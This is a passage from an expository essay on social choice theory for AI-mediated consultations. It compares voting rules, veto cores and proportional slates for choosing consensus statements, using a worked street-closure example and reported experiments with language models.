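Each resident's views are consistent, but the views in the majority row aren't. An accurate report would show the council that most residents think the street is dangerous, most think traffic could go elsewhere, and most oppose the closure that follows from those two beliefs, even though no resident holds all three views. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

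A majority can even accept every premise of an argument while the whole group rejects its conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so every point has the support of two of the three, but all three vote against the sacrifice.

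List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They consider any method that accepts every combination of consistent individual views, treats all people alike, and treats all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict. If the agenda contains at least two separate claims and their conjunction, no such method can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments that includes everything that follows from them. Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that later theorems superseded this one, but the basic difficulty remains.

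The council could avoid the contradiction in several ways, but each has a drawback. It could take votes only on the reasons and draw the conclusion itself, but it would then close a street that two of the three residents want open. It could take a vote only on closure and give no reasons. Or it could report only findings with very wide support. According to List and Pettit, ruling out contradictions among $k$ propositions requires each finding to have the support of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the group. For a report with 20 findings, this is more than 95 per cent, so few consultations would have anything left to report.

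If a language model writes the report, nobody may notice the contradiction. A model told to write a coherent summary has to soften or omit one of the three majority findings, and the official who reads it can't tell which. The better remedy is probably to report how many people hold each combination of views. That takes more space, but it shows the council that the trader and the disabled resident oppose closure for different reasons, and that a diversion might win over one of them.

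### Control over one's own words

Arrow's conditions don't guarantee anyone the final say over personal matters. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, requires that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of options that differ only in something personal, such as whether that person sleeps on their back or their belly. Sen describes this as liberty in an "extremely weak form". He proves that no rule can meet this requirement, respect every unanimous preference and handle all possible combinations of preferences.

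His own example, retold by Econlib, is about whether Mr Prude or Mr Lewd should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same clash can occur in a consultation report. Suppose the council's report has room for one personal story. It could print the disabled resident's account of a fall, the trader's account of lost income, or neither. The disabled resident is private and would prefer neither, but she would rather the report printed her story than the trader's. The trader thinks stories make officials pay attention and that her story makes the better case for letting vehicles in, so he would most like to see hers, then his own, then neither.

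If each of them decides whether their own story is printed, she can choose no story over hers, and he can choose his story over none, so the report prints his. But both would rather it printed hers. If the council follows their unanimous preference, it publishes her account of a fall without her consent.

Agency and consensus do conflict here, but in fewer cases than the theorem's name might suggest. Nobody has a personal claim over part of "close it at weekends", so Sen's result has little to do with choosing one sentence for a group. It matters for quotations, summaries of individual comments, and AI representatives that speak in somebody's name. Even then, the conflict arises only when people care how others are represented, so there would be none if the trader had no opinion about her story.

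Letting people waive their control also helps. Once the disabled resident learns that the trader's story will appear if hers doesn't, she may agree to publish hers. That satisfies both of them by their own rankings, although it is uncomfortable that she gives up her privacy under such pressure. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the paradox can return even if the theory allows people to describe the same events differently, as residents do.

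### The Schulze method and the problem of near-copies

To choose one statement for a group, a designer needs a voting rule that works even if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Habermas Machine uses the *Schulze method*, which first counts how many people prefer each statement in every pair. It then looks for chains of majorities that lead from one statement to another, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. One statement ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than any chain back.

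For example, suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a to b, 55 prefer b to c, and 52 prefer c to a. Statement a reaches c by way of b with a strength of 55, while c reaches a with a strength of 52, so a ranks above c. Statement a also ranks above b, so it wins. In effect, the method drops the narrowest majority in the circle, the 52 people who prefer c to a. When one statement beats every other head to head, as a does on the street, the method always picks it.

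The main argument for using the Schulze method with a language model is that it is *clone-proof*, meaning that an extra copy of a statement makes no difference. Models often write nearly the same thing several times, and copies can distort the results of other voting rules. Suppose the model drafts "close it to cars" in two wordings that the pedestrians like equally. If the council counts first choices, the pedestrians' 52 votes may split into 26 and 26, and the traders' "keep it open" would then win with 29.

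Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that the method is still wrong for this purpose because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. They accept that minority opinions influenced the Habermas Machine's statements on average in its trials, but they want a guarantee that holds for every group. They also use clone-proofness as an argument against the method. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and people see the neutral ones as interchangeable, but slightly more than half prefer the insult. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 as a single option, so the insult wins. Clone-proofness also covers only drafts that every voter treats as equivalent, and in practice somebody usually has a reason to prefer one wording.

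Whether the majority should win depends on what the council uses the statement for. If it is deciding what to do with the street, there is a respectable case, which Lazar and Manuali would make, for following 52 people out of 100. But if it announces that residents have found common ground in "close it to cars", the traders can fairly object.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

Chooi and colleagues prefer a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981, the *proportional veto core*. The idea is that a group with 30 per cent of the voters should be able to rule out roughly the 30 per cent of options that it likes least. Let there be $n$ voters and $m$ options. A coalition $T$ blocks option $x$ if there is a set of options $S$ such that every member of $T$ prefers everything in $S$ to $x$, and

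$$\frac{|S|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The core contains the options that no coalition blocks. The larger the coalition, the fewer better options its members have to agree on.

In the street example, the pedestrians are 0.52 of the voters, so to block a statement they must all prefer more than 0.48 of the options to it. Three out of five is enough. They prefer a, e and d to c, and all four other statements to b, so they block both b and c. The traders need more than 0.71, which takes four statements, so they can block only a, the one they like least. The disabled residents need more than 0.81, but four out of five is only 0.8, so they can't block anything by themselves and rely on the pedestrians to block b.

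That leaves d and e. The pedestrians and the disabled residents all prefer e to d, but to block d they would together have to prefer more than 0.29 of the options to it, and e is only 0.2. No coalition can block e either. The core therefore protects the traders as intended, by removing the statement they rated 0. It also keeps d, "make it safe and pleasant", because a veto is only useful against a statement that people reject, and d contains nothing they would object to.

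A mediator that searches for acceptable wording may run into this often. Tessler and colleagues worry that in very large groups, optimising for endorsement could yield "short, bland statements that say little of substance". When several statements are in the core, Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score. In the street example, that would be e, by 271 points to 229. But a vague statement would beat e if residents ranked it higher. A council that wants an answer about cars has to ask for one, for instance by accepting only drafts that specify when cars may use the street.

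A bridging method looks for approval across groups that somebody has already identified. The core has the clear advantage of protecting any coalition, including one that nobody thought to look for. For example, if some pedestrians and some traders shared a fear of crime, they could use their combined veto without anyone having to label them as a group.

### Choosing from an unlimited supply of statements

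Moulin's definition assumes a fixed list, but a language model can always write another draft. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the share of options with a probability. Let $\mu(S)$ be the chance that the model's next draft falls in the set $S$. A coalition now blocks a statement if all its members prefer everything in $S$ to that statement and

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small allowance that makes blocking harder. The allowance is necessary because with unlimited drafts everybody might always prefer the next one, and then without it nothing would survive. With it, at least a share $\epsilon$ of all drafts is sure to be in the core. The proof gives every voter an equal veto over drafts, with a total veto of $1-\epsilon$ between them, so that $\epsilon$ must be left at the end.

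A statement can also be scored by its *critical epsilon*, the smallest allowance $\epsilon$ at which no coalition can block it. The best score is 0. If the model is equally likely to write each of the five street statements, d and e score 0, a scores 0.09, c scores 0.21 and b scores 0.51. By this measure, "close it to cars" is closer to common ground than "guarantee disabled access", because everyone except the disabled residents prefers both d and e to "guarantee disabled access".

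To find a statement in the core, the model first writes a batch of drafts. The system then picks a voter at random, deletes the remaining draft that person likes least, and repeats with another random pick until one draft is left. Suppose the batch contains each street statement once. A pedestrian deletes b, a trader deletes a, and another pedestrian deletes c. If the last voter is a trader, she deletes e and the council gets d, but if the last voter comes from either of the other groups, the council gets e.

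A batch this small could give a bad result by chance. Chooi and colleagues prove that a large enough batch gives a statement in the core with any chosen probability below 1, and that the size needed doesn't depend on the number of voters. The size grows roughly with $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the allowance $\epsilon$ takes about four times as many drafts. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For example, suppose the voters are split evenly between two statements, and the model writes one of them slightly more often. Only that statement is in the core, and identifying it takes as many draws as the flips needed to detect a slight bias in a coin.

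For an allowance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 drafts and nearly as many questions. For the first question, somebody has to name the worst of all 10,800 drafts. People find it easier to compare two drafts at a time, but then the simplest version of the procedure takes some 58 million comparisons. About 30 drafts are enough to be 95 per cent sure that at least one is in the core, but it is hard to know which. In practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, and the guarantee would then cover the model's predictions about the residents, not the residents themselves.

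### How the rules did in simulated tests

The formula describes the worst case, but in simulations a much smaller sample was enough. Chooi and colleagues took 100 fictional Americans from an existing set of personas and had a language model write one statement for each on topics such as abortion, policing and healthcare. The same model, playing each persona, ranked all 100 statements. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and scored its choice against the full set.

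A rule designed to find the core had an average critical epsilon of 0.0014 or less on all six topics. On abortion it averaged 0.0008, compared with 0.0075 for the Borda count, 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0865 for counting first choices. On every topic, counting first choices did worse than picking a statement at random. The rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections.

As expected, the rule designed to find the core did best on a test of closeness to the core. But the Schulze method's average critical epsilon was also low, at 0.0108, which means that on average a coalition had about one percentage point more support than it needed to block the statement. So the case against the Schulze method rests on what it allows in a badly divided group, like the one on the street, and not on its usual results.

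The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement. When it was given the 20 statements and the rankings, it scored between 0.0025 and 0.0095. By Chooi and colleagues' own figures, this version beat the Schulze method on only two of the six topics, although they describe such statements as better than those of many standard rules, including Schulze's. The model did much worse when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, a model given only the topic averaged 0.2775, compared with 0.1751 for a random statement. Adding descriptions of the voters improved its score to 0.1065, but the rule designed to find the core scored 0.0013. The model seems to have written toward a middle position that wasn't the middle of this group. This is a good reason for a council in a town with unusual politics to use an explicit rule.

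All of these voters were simulated, and simulated preferences can be wrong. In one preliminary test, the researchers had the model score the statements instead of ranking them in stages, and the resulting rankings almost exactly reversed the order in which the statements were presented. They therefore used another method, but the tests still show only how the rules perform on a model's simulation of public opinion.

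### How the model's habits change the core

Because $\mu$ measures how often the model writes something, two models can give the same residents different cores. Chooi and colleagues regard this partly as a strength. If only one draft in a hundred insults a minority, a coalition with just over 1 per cent of the voters can block that draft, as long as its members prefer all the others. They add that the people concerned must find the choice of model broadly acceptable, and suggest a model without the later training that tends to shift its politics, a model trained specially for the task, or drafts written from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. Another option is to give more weight to statements that people like more.

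These choices matter a great deal on the street:

| How often the model writes each statement | Statements in the core |
|---|---|
| All five equally often | d and e |
| In proportion to first choices: a 52%, b 29%, c 19% | a |
| In proportion to ratings: a 21.5%, b 13.2%, c 13.9%, d 24.3%, e 27.1% | e |

In the second row, each draft states a random resident's favourite. The pedestrians then supply 52 per cent of the drafts and need only 48 per cent to block everything else, so the minority loses its protection and the result is the same as under the Schulze method. Real residents would write more varied statements, which would weaken the pedestrians' power to block other statements. In the third row, each resident has one unit of weight and divides it between the statements according to their ratings. The vague statement narrowly drops out because the pedestrians prefer a and e to it, and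 these together make up 48.6 per cent of the drafts.

This is the best reply to the attack on clone-proofness. The Schulze method picks *a* in all three rows, however often the model repeats a statement. Under the veto core, whoever trains or prompts the model can change who has an effective veto, and residents would find this harder to spot than a change to the voting rule. A council that uses the core should therefore publish how it generates its drafts, and preferably check whether the result holds under a different method.

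### Adding, multiplying or protecting the lowest rating

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule uses only rankings. Using ratings as well makes more rules possible, provided that one person's 4 means roughly the same as another's. The utilitarian rule mentioned earlier uses the sum of the ratings, and the Rawlsian rule, which economists also call *egalitarian*, uses the lowest rating. A third rule, *Nash welfare*, multiplies everyone's ratings together, $\prod_i u_i(s)$. The table shows this as a geometric mean, which is on the same 0 to 5 scale as the ratings.

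| Statement | Sum of ratings | Lowest rating | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 279 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 145 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 176 | 1 | 1.4 |
| d | 300 | 3 | 3.0 |
| e | 342 | 2 | 3.3 |

The egalitarian rule picks d, and the other two pick e. Nash welfare lies between the others because it gives more weight to gains for people who have little. If the traders rated e at 1 instead of 2, e would still have the highest sum, at 313, but its geometric mean would fall to 2.7 and Nash welfare would pick d. Under Nash welfare, a resident has no reason to double all her ratings, because that doubles every product and doesn't change the choice. But multiplication creates a different reason to exaggerate, because a single rating of 0 makes the product 0 and so one trader could block e.

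*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies these objectives while the model is writing, instead of voting on finished drafts. A language model builds text from *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson prompt a separate copy of the model with each participant's opinion. If a participant's copy gives a token a high probability, the method treats that token as one that suits the participant. The system then follows the egalitarian rule by searching for the text that best suits its least satisfied participant. To keep the search manageable, it carries forward only the four most promising partial sentences at each step.

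Blair and Larson tested the token-by-token search on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each finished statement by how unlikely it was under the model copy of the participant for whom it was least likely, so lower scores are better. The search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's own statements. The comparison favours the search, because the search was optimising nearly the same quantity that the test measured, and a different model had written the Habermas Machine's statements. More importantly, a person may disagree with a statement that is likely under their model copy. Blair and Larson compared likelihood with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The two matched better when the model saw more of what each person had written, but Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "somewhat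 low" even with the full opinion.

Blair and Larson point out that when no next word suits everybody, a system that looks only one word ahead may choose an uninformative, noncommittal one. Looking several words ahead can help, because a sentence that starts with a controversial claim may go on to qualify it. The search might then reach "close it at weekends" instead of stopping at "make it safe and pleasant", although an egalitarian score would still rank the vaguer statement higher if the traders preferred it.

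Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee for a lottery over complete texts, with probabilities that maximise Nash welfare, but not for a single statement. Under this lottery, no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off. On the street, the lottery would always select e. If only a and b were available, it would select a with a probability of 71 per cent and b with 29 per cent, in proportion to the number of residents who prefer each. In a small simulation, coalitions could gain more by abandoning the utilitarian choice as opinions became more polarised, but could never gain by abandoning the Nash lottery.

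The proof requires a list of every possible text, and the number of texts multiplies with each token. Blair and Larson shorten the list by choosing several tokens at a time, but then the guarantee covers only the texts that remain. A council would also have trouble defending a lottery. The traders may accept a 29 per cent chance beforehand, but if they lose the draw, the published report contains nothing they wanted. If the report had room for several statements, the council could give each group some of that space instead of a chance at all of it.

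## What social choice theory proves about choosing several statements

If the council publishes several statements about the street, it doesn't have to find one that everybody accepts. A short list like this is called a *slate*, and it can include both "close it to cars" and "keep it open". A slate eases the conflict between consensus and pluralism because each statement needs agreement only among the residents it represents. Chooi and colleagues note that a slate can protect minorities even when none of its statements is common ground.

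But a slate of several statements gives the council no single position to act on, so somebody still has to decide whether cars may use the street. A short slate also leaves small groups out. With four places for 100 residents, each place represents 25 people, so the 52 pedestrians and the 29 traders are large enough groups to claim one, but the 19 disabled residents aren't. Elections have similar cut-offs. Flanigan and Volić describe the usual quota for the single transferable vote, a ranked system that fills several seats at once. For four seats and 100 voters, the quota is 21 votes.

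### When a group has a claim to a place

In 2017 Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed a condition called *justified representation* for elections in which people approve as many candidates as they like. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) applies it to opinions. Suppose $n$ people share a slate of $k$ opinions. The slate satisfies the condition if every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same opinion includes someone who approves of an opinion on the slate.

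This requirement is easy to meet in the street example. Everyone rated d, "make it safe and pleasant", at 3, which the council counts as approval, so any slate that contains d passes. The council could publish a, c, d and e and leave out the traders' "keep it open". All 29 traders rated that statement 5, but they have no claim under the requirement because they also approve of d.

Ratings would fix part of this, because the traders could then ask for a statement they rate 5. But one place would still satisfy a group of any size. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of ten people, nine of whom hold one opinion and one the opposite. A report that gives both opinions equal space passes, although it would badly mislead anyone who took it to show how many people hold each opinion.

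Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Generative Social Choice*, therefore propose *balanced justified representation*. It matches each person $i$ to one statement on the slate, $\omega(i)$, and every statement gets $n/k$ people, rounded up or down. A coalition $T$ has a claim against the slate if there is a statement $x$ and a rating $t$ such that

$$|T| \geq \frac{n}{k} \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(x) \geq t > u_i(\omega(i)) \ \text{ for every } i \in T.$$

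The slate passes if there is a balanced matching in which, for every statement and every threshold $t$, fewer than $n/k$ people rate that statement at $t$ or higher but are matched to one they rate below $t$.

A slate of a, b, c and d fails, even though it has each group's favourite and a statement nobody minds, because statement a can represent only 25 people. That leaves at least 27 pedestrians with a statement they rate below 5, enough people to claim a second place for statement a. With these five statements, a slate of four passes only if it contains statement a at least twice and b at least once. Fish and colleagues allow repeats, though in practice a language model would write close variants.

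The common rating $t$ is needed because, if a coalition had a claim whenever all its members preferred some other statement, sometimes every slate would face a claim. Fish and colleagues show this with an example of three places and two separate trios, each with preferences that form a cycle. One trio gets at most one place, and two of its three members then prefer the same other statement.

Existing conditions that add up what each person gets from the whole slate can favour vague statements. Suppose two people are choosing a slate of two statements. Each has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two bland statements that both people rate 2. The bland pair gives each person a total of 4, compared with 3 from the specific pair, so those conditions rule out the specific pair. Balanced justified representation accepts only the specific pair, because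 it depends on how well one statement captures each person's view.

Hafid and colleagues restate the balanced condition for yes-or-no votes in a stricter form. Whenever $n/k$ people approve of an opinion, the matching must give that opinion to at least one of them, even if they all approve of what they got. No slate of distinct statements could satisfy this version in the street example. Everyone approves of d, but it can represent only 25 residents. The other 75 approve of d without being matched to it, and any 25 of them are enough to violate the condition.

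### Filling the street's places

Fish and colleagues build the slate one statement at a time. For a slate of four, in each round they look for the statement whose 25th-highest rating among the remaining residents is greatest, add it to the slate, and then set aside the 25 residents who rate it highest.

| Round | Pedestrians, traders and disabled residents left | Statement chosen | Its 25th-highest rating | Set aside |
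|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52, 29, 19 | a | 5 | 25 pedestrians |
| 2 | 27, 29, 19 | a, or a close variant | 5 | 25 pedestrians |
| 3 | 2, 29, 19 | b | 5 | 25 traders |
| 4 | 2, 4, 19 | d | 3 | everyone left |

Statements a and b tie at first, but the slate is the same whichever is chosen first. All 19 disabled residents rate c at 5 and e at 4, but they end up with d because the last round has to suit all 25 remaining people. These include four traders who rate c at 1 and e at 2.

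The balanced condition doesn't even require the slate to include d. Only the last 25 residents could have a claim to a different fourth statement, and all 25 would have to prefer it. No alternative is better for all of them, whichever of the five statements fills the fourth place. The council could therefore print a third version of "close it to cars", which the disabled residents rate 1, and the slate would still meet the condition. It would also be wrong to report d as the opinion of 25 residents, since it is nobody's favourite.

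With six places, the threshold falls to 16.7, so 17 people are enough and the disabled residents earn a place for c. The slate then has three versions of a, plus b, c and d. The council can admit smaller groups by making the slate longer, but the slate would need 20 places to admit a group of five.

### Searching among all possible statements

The street example had only five statements to choose from. Fish and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every statement anybody could write, and they call their approach *generative social choice*. They prove what a procedure guarantees if a language model answers certain questions perfectly, then test how well a real model answers them.

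There are two kinds of question. A *discriminative query* takes a person and a statement and returns the person's rating of it. A *generative query* takes a group $G$ and a number $r$, and returns the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible:

$$\text{GEN}(G, r) = \arg\max_{x} \ \max\nolimits_{(r)} \{u_i(x) : i \in G\}.$$

If $r$ is the size of the whole group, the query finds the statement whose lowest rating from any member is as high as possible. If $r$ is 1, it finds a statement that suits one person perfectly and may suit nobody else. The procedure sets $r$ to about $n/k$ and adds the resulting statement to the slate. It then uses discriminative queries to find the $n/k$ people who rate that statement highest, removes them, and repeats with the people who remain.

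To prove this, take any coalition of at least $n/k$ people who all rate some statement at $t$ or higher, and consider the first round that sets one of them aside. All of them are still present when that round begins, so the query could return their statement. The statement it does return must therefore have an $n/k$-th highest rating of at least $t$. The person set aside is among those who rate it highest, so they rate it at $t$ or higher, and the coalition has no claim.

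The guarantee depends on perfect answers, and the generative query is hard to answer. The model must find the best of all possible statements, whereas Chooi and colleagues' own method only needs it to write another random draft. The model must also read the opinions of everyone who is left, which may be more text than it can handle. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can give the guarantee if each generative query covers somewhat fewer people than one place represents. Even queries that cover an eighth of the population can require an exponential number of attempts.

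Those proofs rely on contrived populations in which almost any small set of people has a statement that appeals to them and nobody else. Real opinions probably have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure this structure by $d$, the size of the largest set of people for which every possible subset has a statement that appeals to exactly that subset. If $d$ is finite, the model can read a random sample in each round, and the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population. The sample size grows roughly with $k^4$, so doubling the number of statements in the slate requires a sample about 16 times as large.

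### A slate on abortion policy

In August 2024, for a revised version of the paper, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. The sample was balanced by gender and by vote in the 2020 election. Participants explained their views in their own words and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, for the queries. When they hid one of a person's ratings, the model's prediction of that rating was off by 0.93 points on average.

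GPT-4o could write a statement for a group of like-minded people but was poor at identifying such groups. The researchers therefore used a clustering method to group people, had the model write a statement for each cluster, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

The slate had five places, each representing 20 people. Three of the statements supported legal abortion in nearly the same words, one opposed it in most cases, and one took a position in between. This looks roughly proportional, because about 60 participants favoured the two example statements that most resembled the first three. About eight participants favoured allowing abortion in the first trimester and restricting it afterwards. They were too few to meet the cut-off, and their position didn't appear on the slate.

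A new sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below 3. This is good evidence that five statements can cover most of the opinion on a divisive question. But the researchers made the match after seeing the ratings, so it doesn't show that the system could identify who held which view. Participants rated the statements one at a time, and nobody said whether the slate as a whole was a fair account of the group.

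The full procedure did only slightly better than a much simpler method, in which the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements at once. On the simpler slate, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, and the average rating was 5.15, compared with 5.31 for the full procedure. The simpler slate was more varied and included a total ban and a limit by stage of pregnancy. The full procedure's slate had less variety but showed how common the main view was. A group needs 20 people to have a claim against a slate. The largest group that preferred a statement from the simpler slate to everything on the full procedure's slate had five people, who favored the total ban. In the other direction, the largest group had nine. A statement on neither slate could have drawn a larger group.

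### Word limits and wrong predictions

Boehmer and colleagues limit the number of words on the slate instead of the number of statements. Each group controls words in proportion to its size. In a 100-word report on the street, the 19 disabled residents would control 19 words, enough for a sentence about access. A small group can therefore get a short statement instead of none, though three people would control only three words.

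They also work out how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Let $\beta$ be the largest error in any predicted rating. For the generative query, let $\gamma$ be the share of possible supporters that its statement attracts, $\delta$ its error in judging ratings, and $\mu$ the share of the permitted length that it explores. A coalition then has a claim only if it has $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as many members as it would need with a perfect model, and all of them are more than $2\beta + \delta$ points below the rating they could have had. For example, if every rating prediction is within one point and the generative query is perfect, the slate can still leave all 29 traders with d, which they rate 3, instead of b, which they rate 5. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings.

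An error of one point is optimistic, because this guarantee depends on the worst error and GPT-4o's *average* error in the abortion study was nearly that large. Newer models may predict better, and in Boehmer and colleagues' simulations with random errors, the slates were much better than the theorem guarantees. Even so, a council that cited the theorem would need to know how large its model's errors about its own residents can be.

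Their system, PROSE, needs only ordinary text from each person. They tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the slates, using a different prompt from the one that had helped choose the statements. PROSE's slates averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale of 1 to 6, while slates that GPT-4o wrote in one go averaged between 2.54 and 3.15. The two prompts were supposed to estimate the same preferences, but their ratings correlated fairly weakly, so at least one of them must estimate those preferences poorly. By the scoring prompt's ratings, between 5 and 19 per cent of the rival statements sampled gave some group a claim against PROSE's slate.

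### Slates drawn from simulated people

Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) worry that a chatbot asked what people ought to do or think will steer the user towards a conclusion. In *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, they suggest that the chatbot consult simulations of people from a relevant population and reflect their views. This is meant to protect the user's agency, but it does nothing for the agency of the people simulated, who can't correct what their simulations say.

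A chatbot can't question thousands of simulations before each reply. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies how to pick a few, such as 10 out of 1,000. Its condition lets a group claim several places if it is large enough. To meet this condition, the paper's method gives each of the $n$ people a budget of 1 and gradually lowers the rating that counts as approval. Once an answer's approvers have $n/k$ left between them, where $k$ is the number of places, the method deducts that amount from their budgets and adds the answer to the slate.

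Suppose the statements came from perfect simulations of the 100 residents, each giving its resident's favourite. The only proposals would be a, b and c. At a rating of 5, the pedestrians would buy two places for a and the traders one for b. The remaining budget of 25 would go unspent until the required rating fell to 1, when everybody would approve of c. The fourth place would then go to c, the disabled residents' own statement, because nobody had proposed a compromise. Where the statements come from can therefore matter as much to a small group as the number of places.

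Real simulations aren't perfect. Kraiczy and colleagues represent preferences and answers as directions in space, so that a smaller angle means a better fit. Let $\alpha$ be the largest angle between what a person prefers and what their simulation says. To save time, the system also predicts the answers before deciding which simulations to run, and $\eta$ is the largest error in those predictions. If a large enough group could all have had an answer within an angle $\beta$ of their preferences, the slate is sure to contain an answer within

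$$\beta + 2\alpha + 4\eta$$

of at least one member's preference. With $\beta$ and $\alpha$ at 10 degrees and $\eta$ at 5, that is 50 degrees. An answer at 90 degrees has nothing to do with what the person wants.

Kraiczy and colleagues couldn't measure $\alpha$ because they had no access to the real people's preferences. In their experiments, they treated it as zero and tested only whether the slate represents the simulations. One experiment simulated 310 participants from a discussion of the 2024 US campus protests on Remesh, a platform similar to Polis. Their method met the condition more often than random choice or a standard clustering method, but less reliably as slates grew longer.

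One of their examples shows how proportionality can work against pluralism. They asked the simulations whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when investing. About 80 per cent leaned towards yes, so the dissenters were too few to earn a place on a slate of four. The two rival methods included a dissenting statement anyway and failed the test, because this left the majority too little space. A reader who wanted to know the arguments on both sides might prefer one of the slates that failed.

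As with the veto core, a guarantee based on predicted preferences covers only the predictions. Errors that affect a whole group are especially dangerous. If a model misclassified most of the traders as mild supporters of closing the street, the traders would no longer appear as a group of 29, and a slate without "keep it open" could pass every check on the predicted ratings.

Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the slate would stand only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group a claim. If the slate failed this check, the organisers could run the process again or choose a slate from the statements people had voted on. One trader who wrote "keep it open" could expose the mistake, provided the other traders voted. The check can't find a better statement that nobody wrote,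 and it takes participants a lot of work. If all 100 residents wrote a statement and rated everyone's, the council would need 10,000 ratings.

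## Tests of selection rules and AI summaries on recorded opinions

Theorems about slates cover the worst case, but a council also needs to know how much the choice of method matters for the opinions people actually submit. Researchers can test this by running several methods on the opinions and votes from a past discussion, so that only the method differs. They can then count how many of the original participants approve of nothing on each slate. They can't learn from this test whether those participants would accept the slate anyway, or whether reading it would change anyone's mind.

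### Choosing from statements people wrote

Hafid and colleagues compared selection rules using discussions that samples of the US public had held on Remesh about protest and the right to assemble. Participants answered each question in their own words and voted on a few other people's answers. Each of the six questions had between 105 and 307 participants and about as many opinions. On the two "controversial" questions, more than 20 per cent of participants approved of none of five opinions picked at random. On the other four, the figure was below 5 per cent, so almost any five opinions would have been good enough.

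The researchers scored each slate in several ways. They counted the people who approved of nothing on it, both overall and in the median political group. They measured consensus by the approval an opinion gets in the political group that likes it least, and took the best opinion on the slate $S$:

$$\text{Consensus}(S) = \max_{s \in S} \ \min_{g} \ \text{approval}_g(s)$$

Diversity had two measures. The distance $d$ between two opinions is the share of participants who vote differently on them. The *coverage gap* is the distance from the slate to the opinion it covers worst:

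$$\text{Gap}(S) = \max_{o \notin S} \ \min_{s \in S} \ d(o,s)$$

*Redundancy* is the share of opinions on the slate that nearly duplicate another opinion on it. Hafid and colleagues treat two opinions as near-duplicates if the distance between them is 0.8 or less.

These measures can conflict, as in the shopping street example. If the council has room for two statements, it could publish d and e, which have the highest total approval, or a and b, which state the two sides of the dispute.

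| Measure | d "make it safe and pleasant" and e "close it at weekends, with disabled access" | a "close it to cars" and b "keep it open" |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who approve of neither | 0% | 19% |
| Consensus | 100% | 0% |
| Coverage gap (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Redundancy | 50% | 0% |

Everybody is pleased with the first slate, but it doesn't show that the traders want the street open. The second slate makes the dispute clear but contains nothing for the disabled residents.

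The test compared six selection rules. An engagement rule chose the opinions with the most approvals, and a bridging rule chose those with the highest approval in the political group that liked them least. A diversity rule was designed to keep the coverage gap small. Two more rules approximated justified representation and its balanced version. The researchers' own rule, DiverseBJR, adds diversity to the balanced version. Like the procedure of Fish and colleagues, it fills the $k$ places on a slate one at a time and sets aside a share of supporters after each choice. It picks the opinion with the most approval among the remaining people and breaks ties in favour of opinions with fewer near-duplicates. If no opinion has enough support left, it fills the place at random, avoiding near-duplicates of earlier choices when a check shows that this would not endanger the balance.

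On the controversial questions, DiverseBJR typically left the fewest people unrepresented when the slate had only two or three opinions. The engagement rule did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse, because the most popular opinions tend to have the same supporters. Bridging did better than engagement but usually worse than the representation rules. On longer slates, the diversity rule could do better than both justified representation and its balanced version. As their designs would suggest, bridging had the highest consensus, and the diversity rule had the best coverage and the lowest redundancy. DiverseBJR had the second-lowest redundancy and roughly matched engagement on consensus.

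No rule did best on every measure. This doesn't prove that every slate must sacrifice something important, because most of the rules serve only one aim each. On the street, a slate of d and b would match the better figure in each of the first three rows of the table. It would fail only on redundancy, and only because the threshold of 0.8 is generous.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) used the same Remesh discussions in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. They chose slates of eight comments on ten questions, first by score alone and then while also requiring the slate to satisfy justified representation.

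| What the slate maximises | Unrepresented, score alone | Unrepresented, with the condition | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
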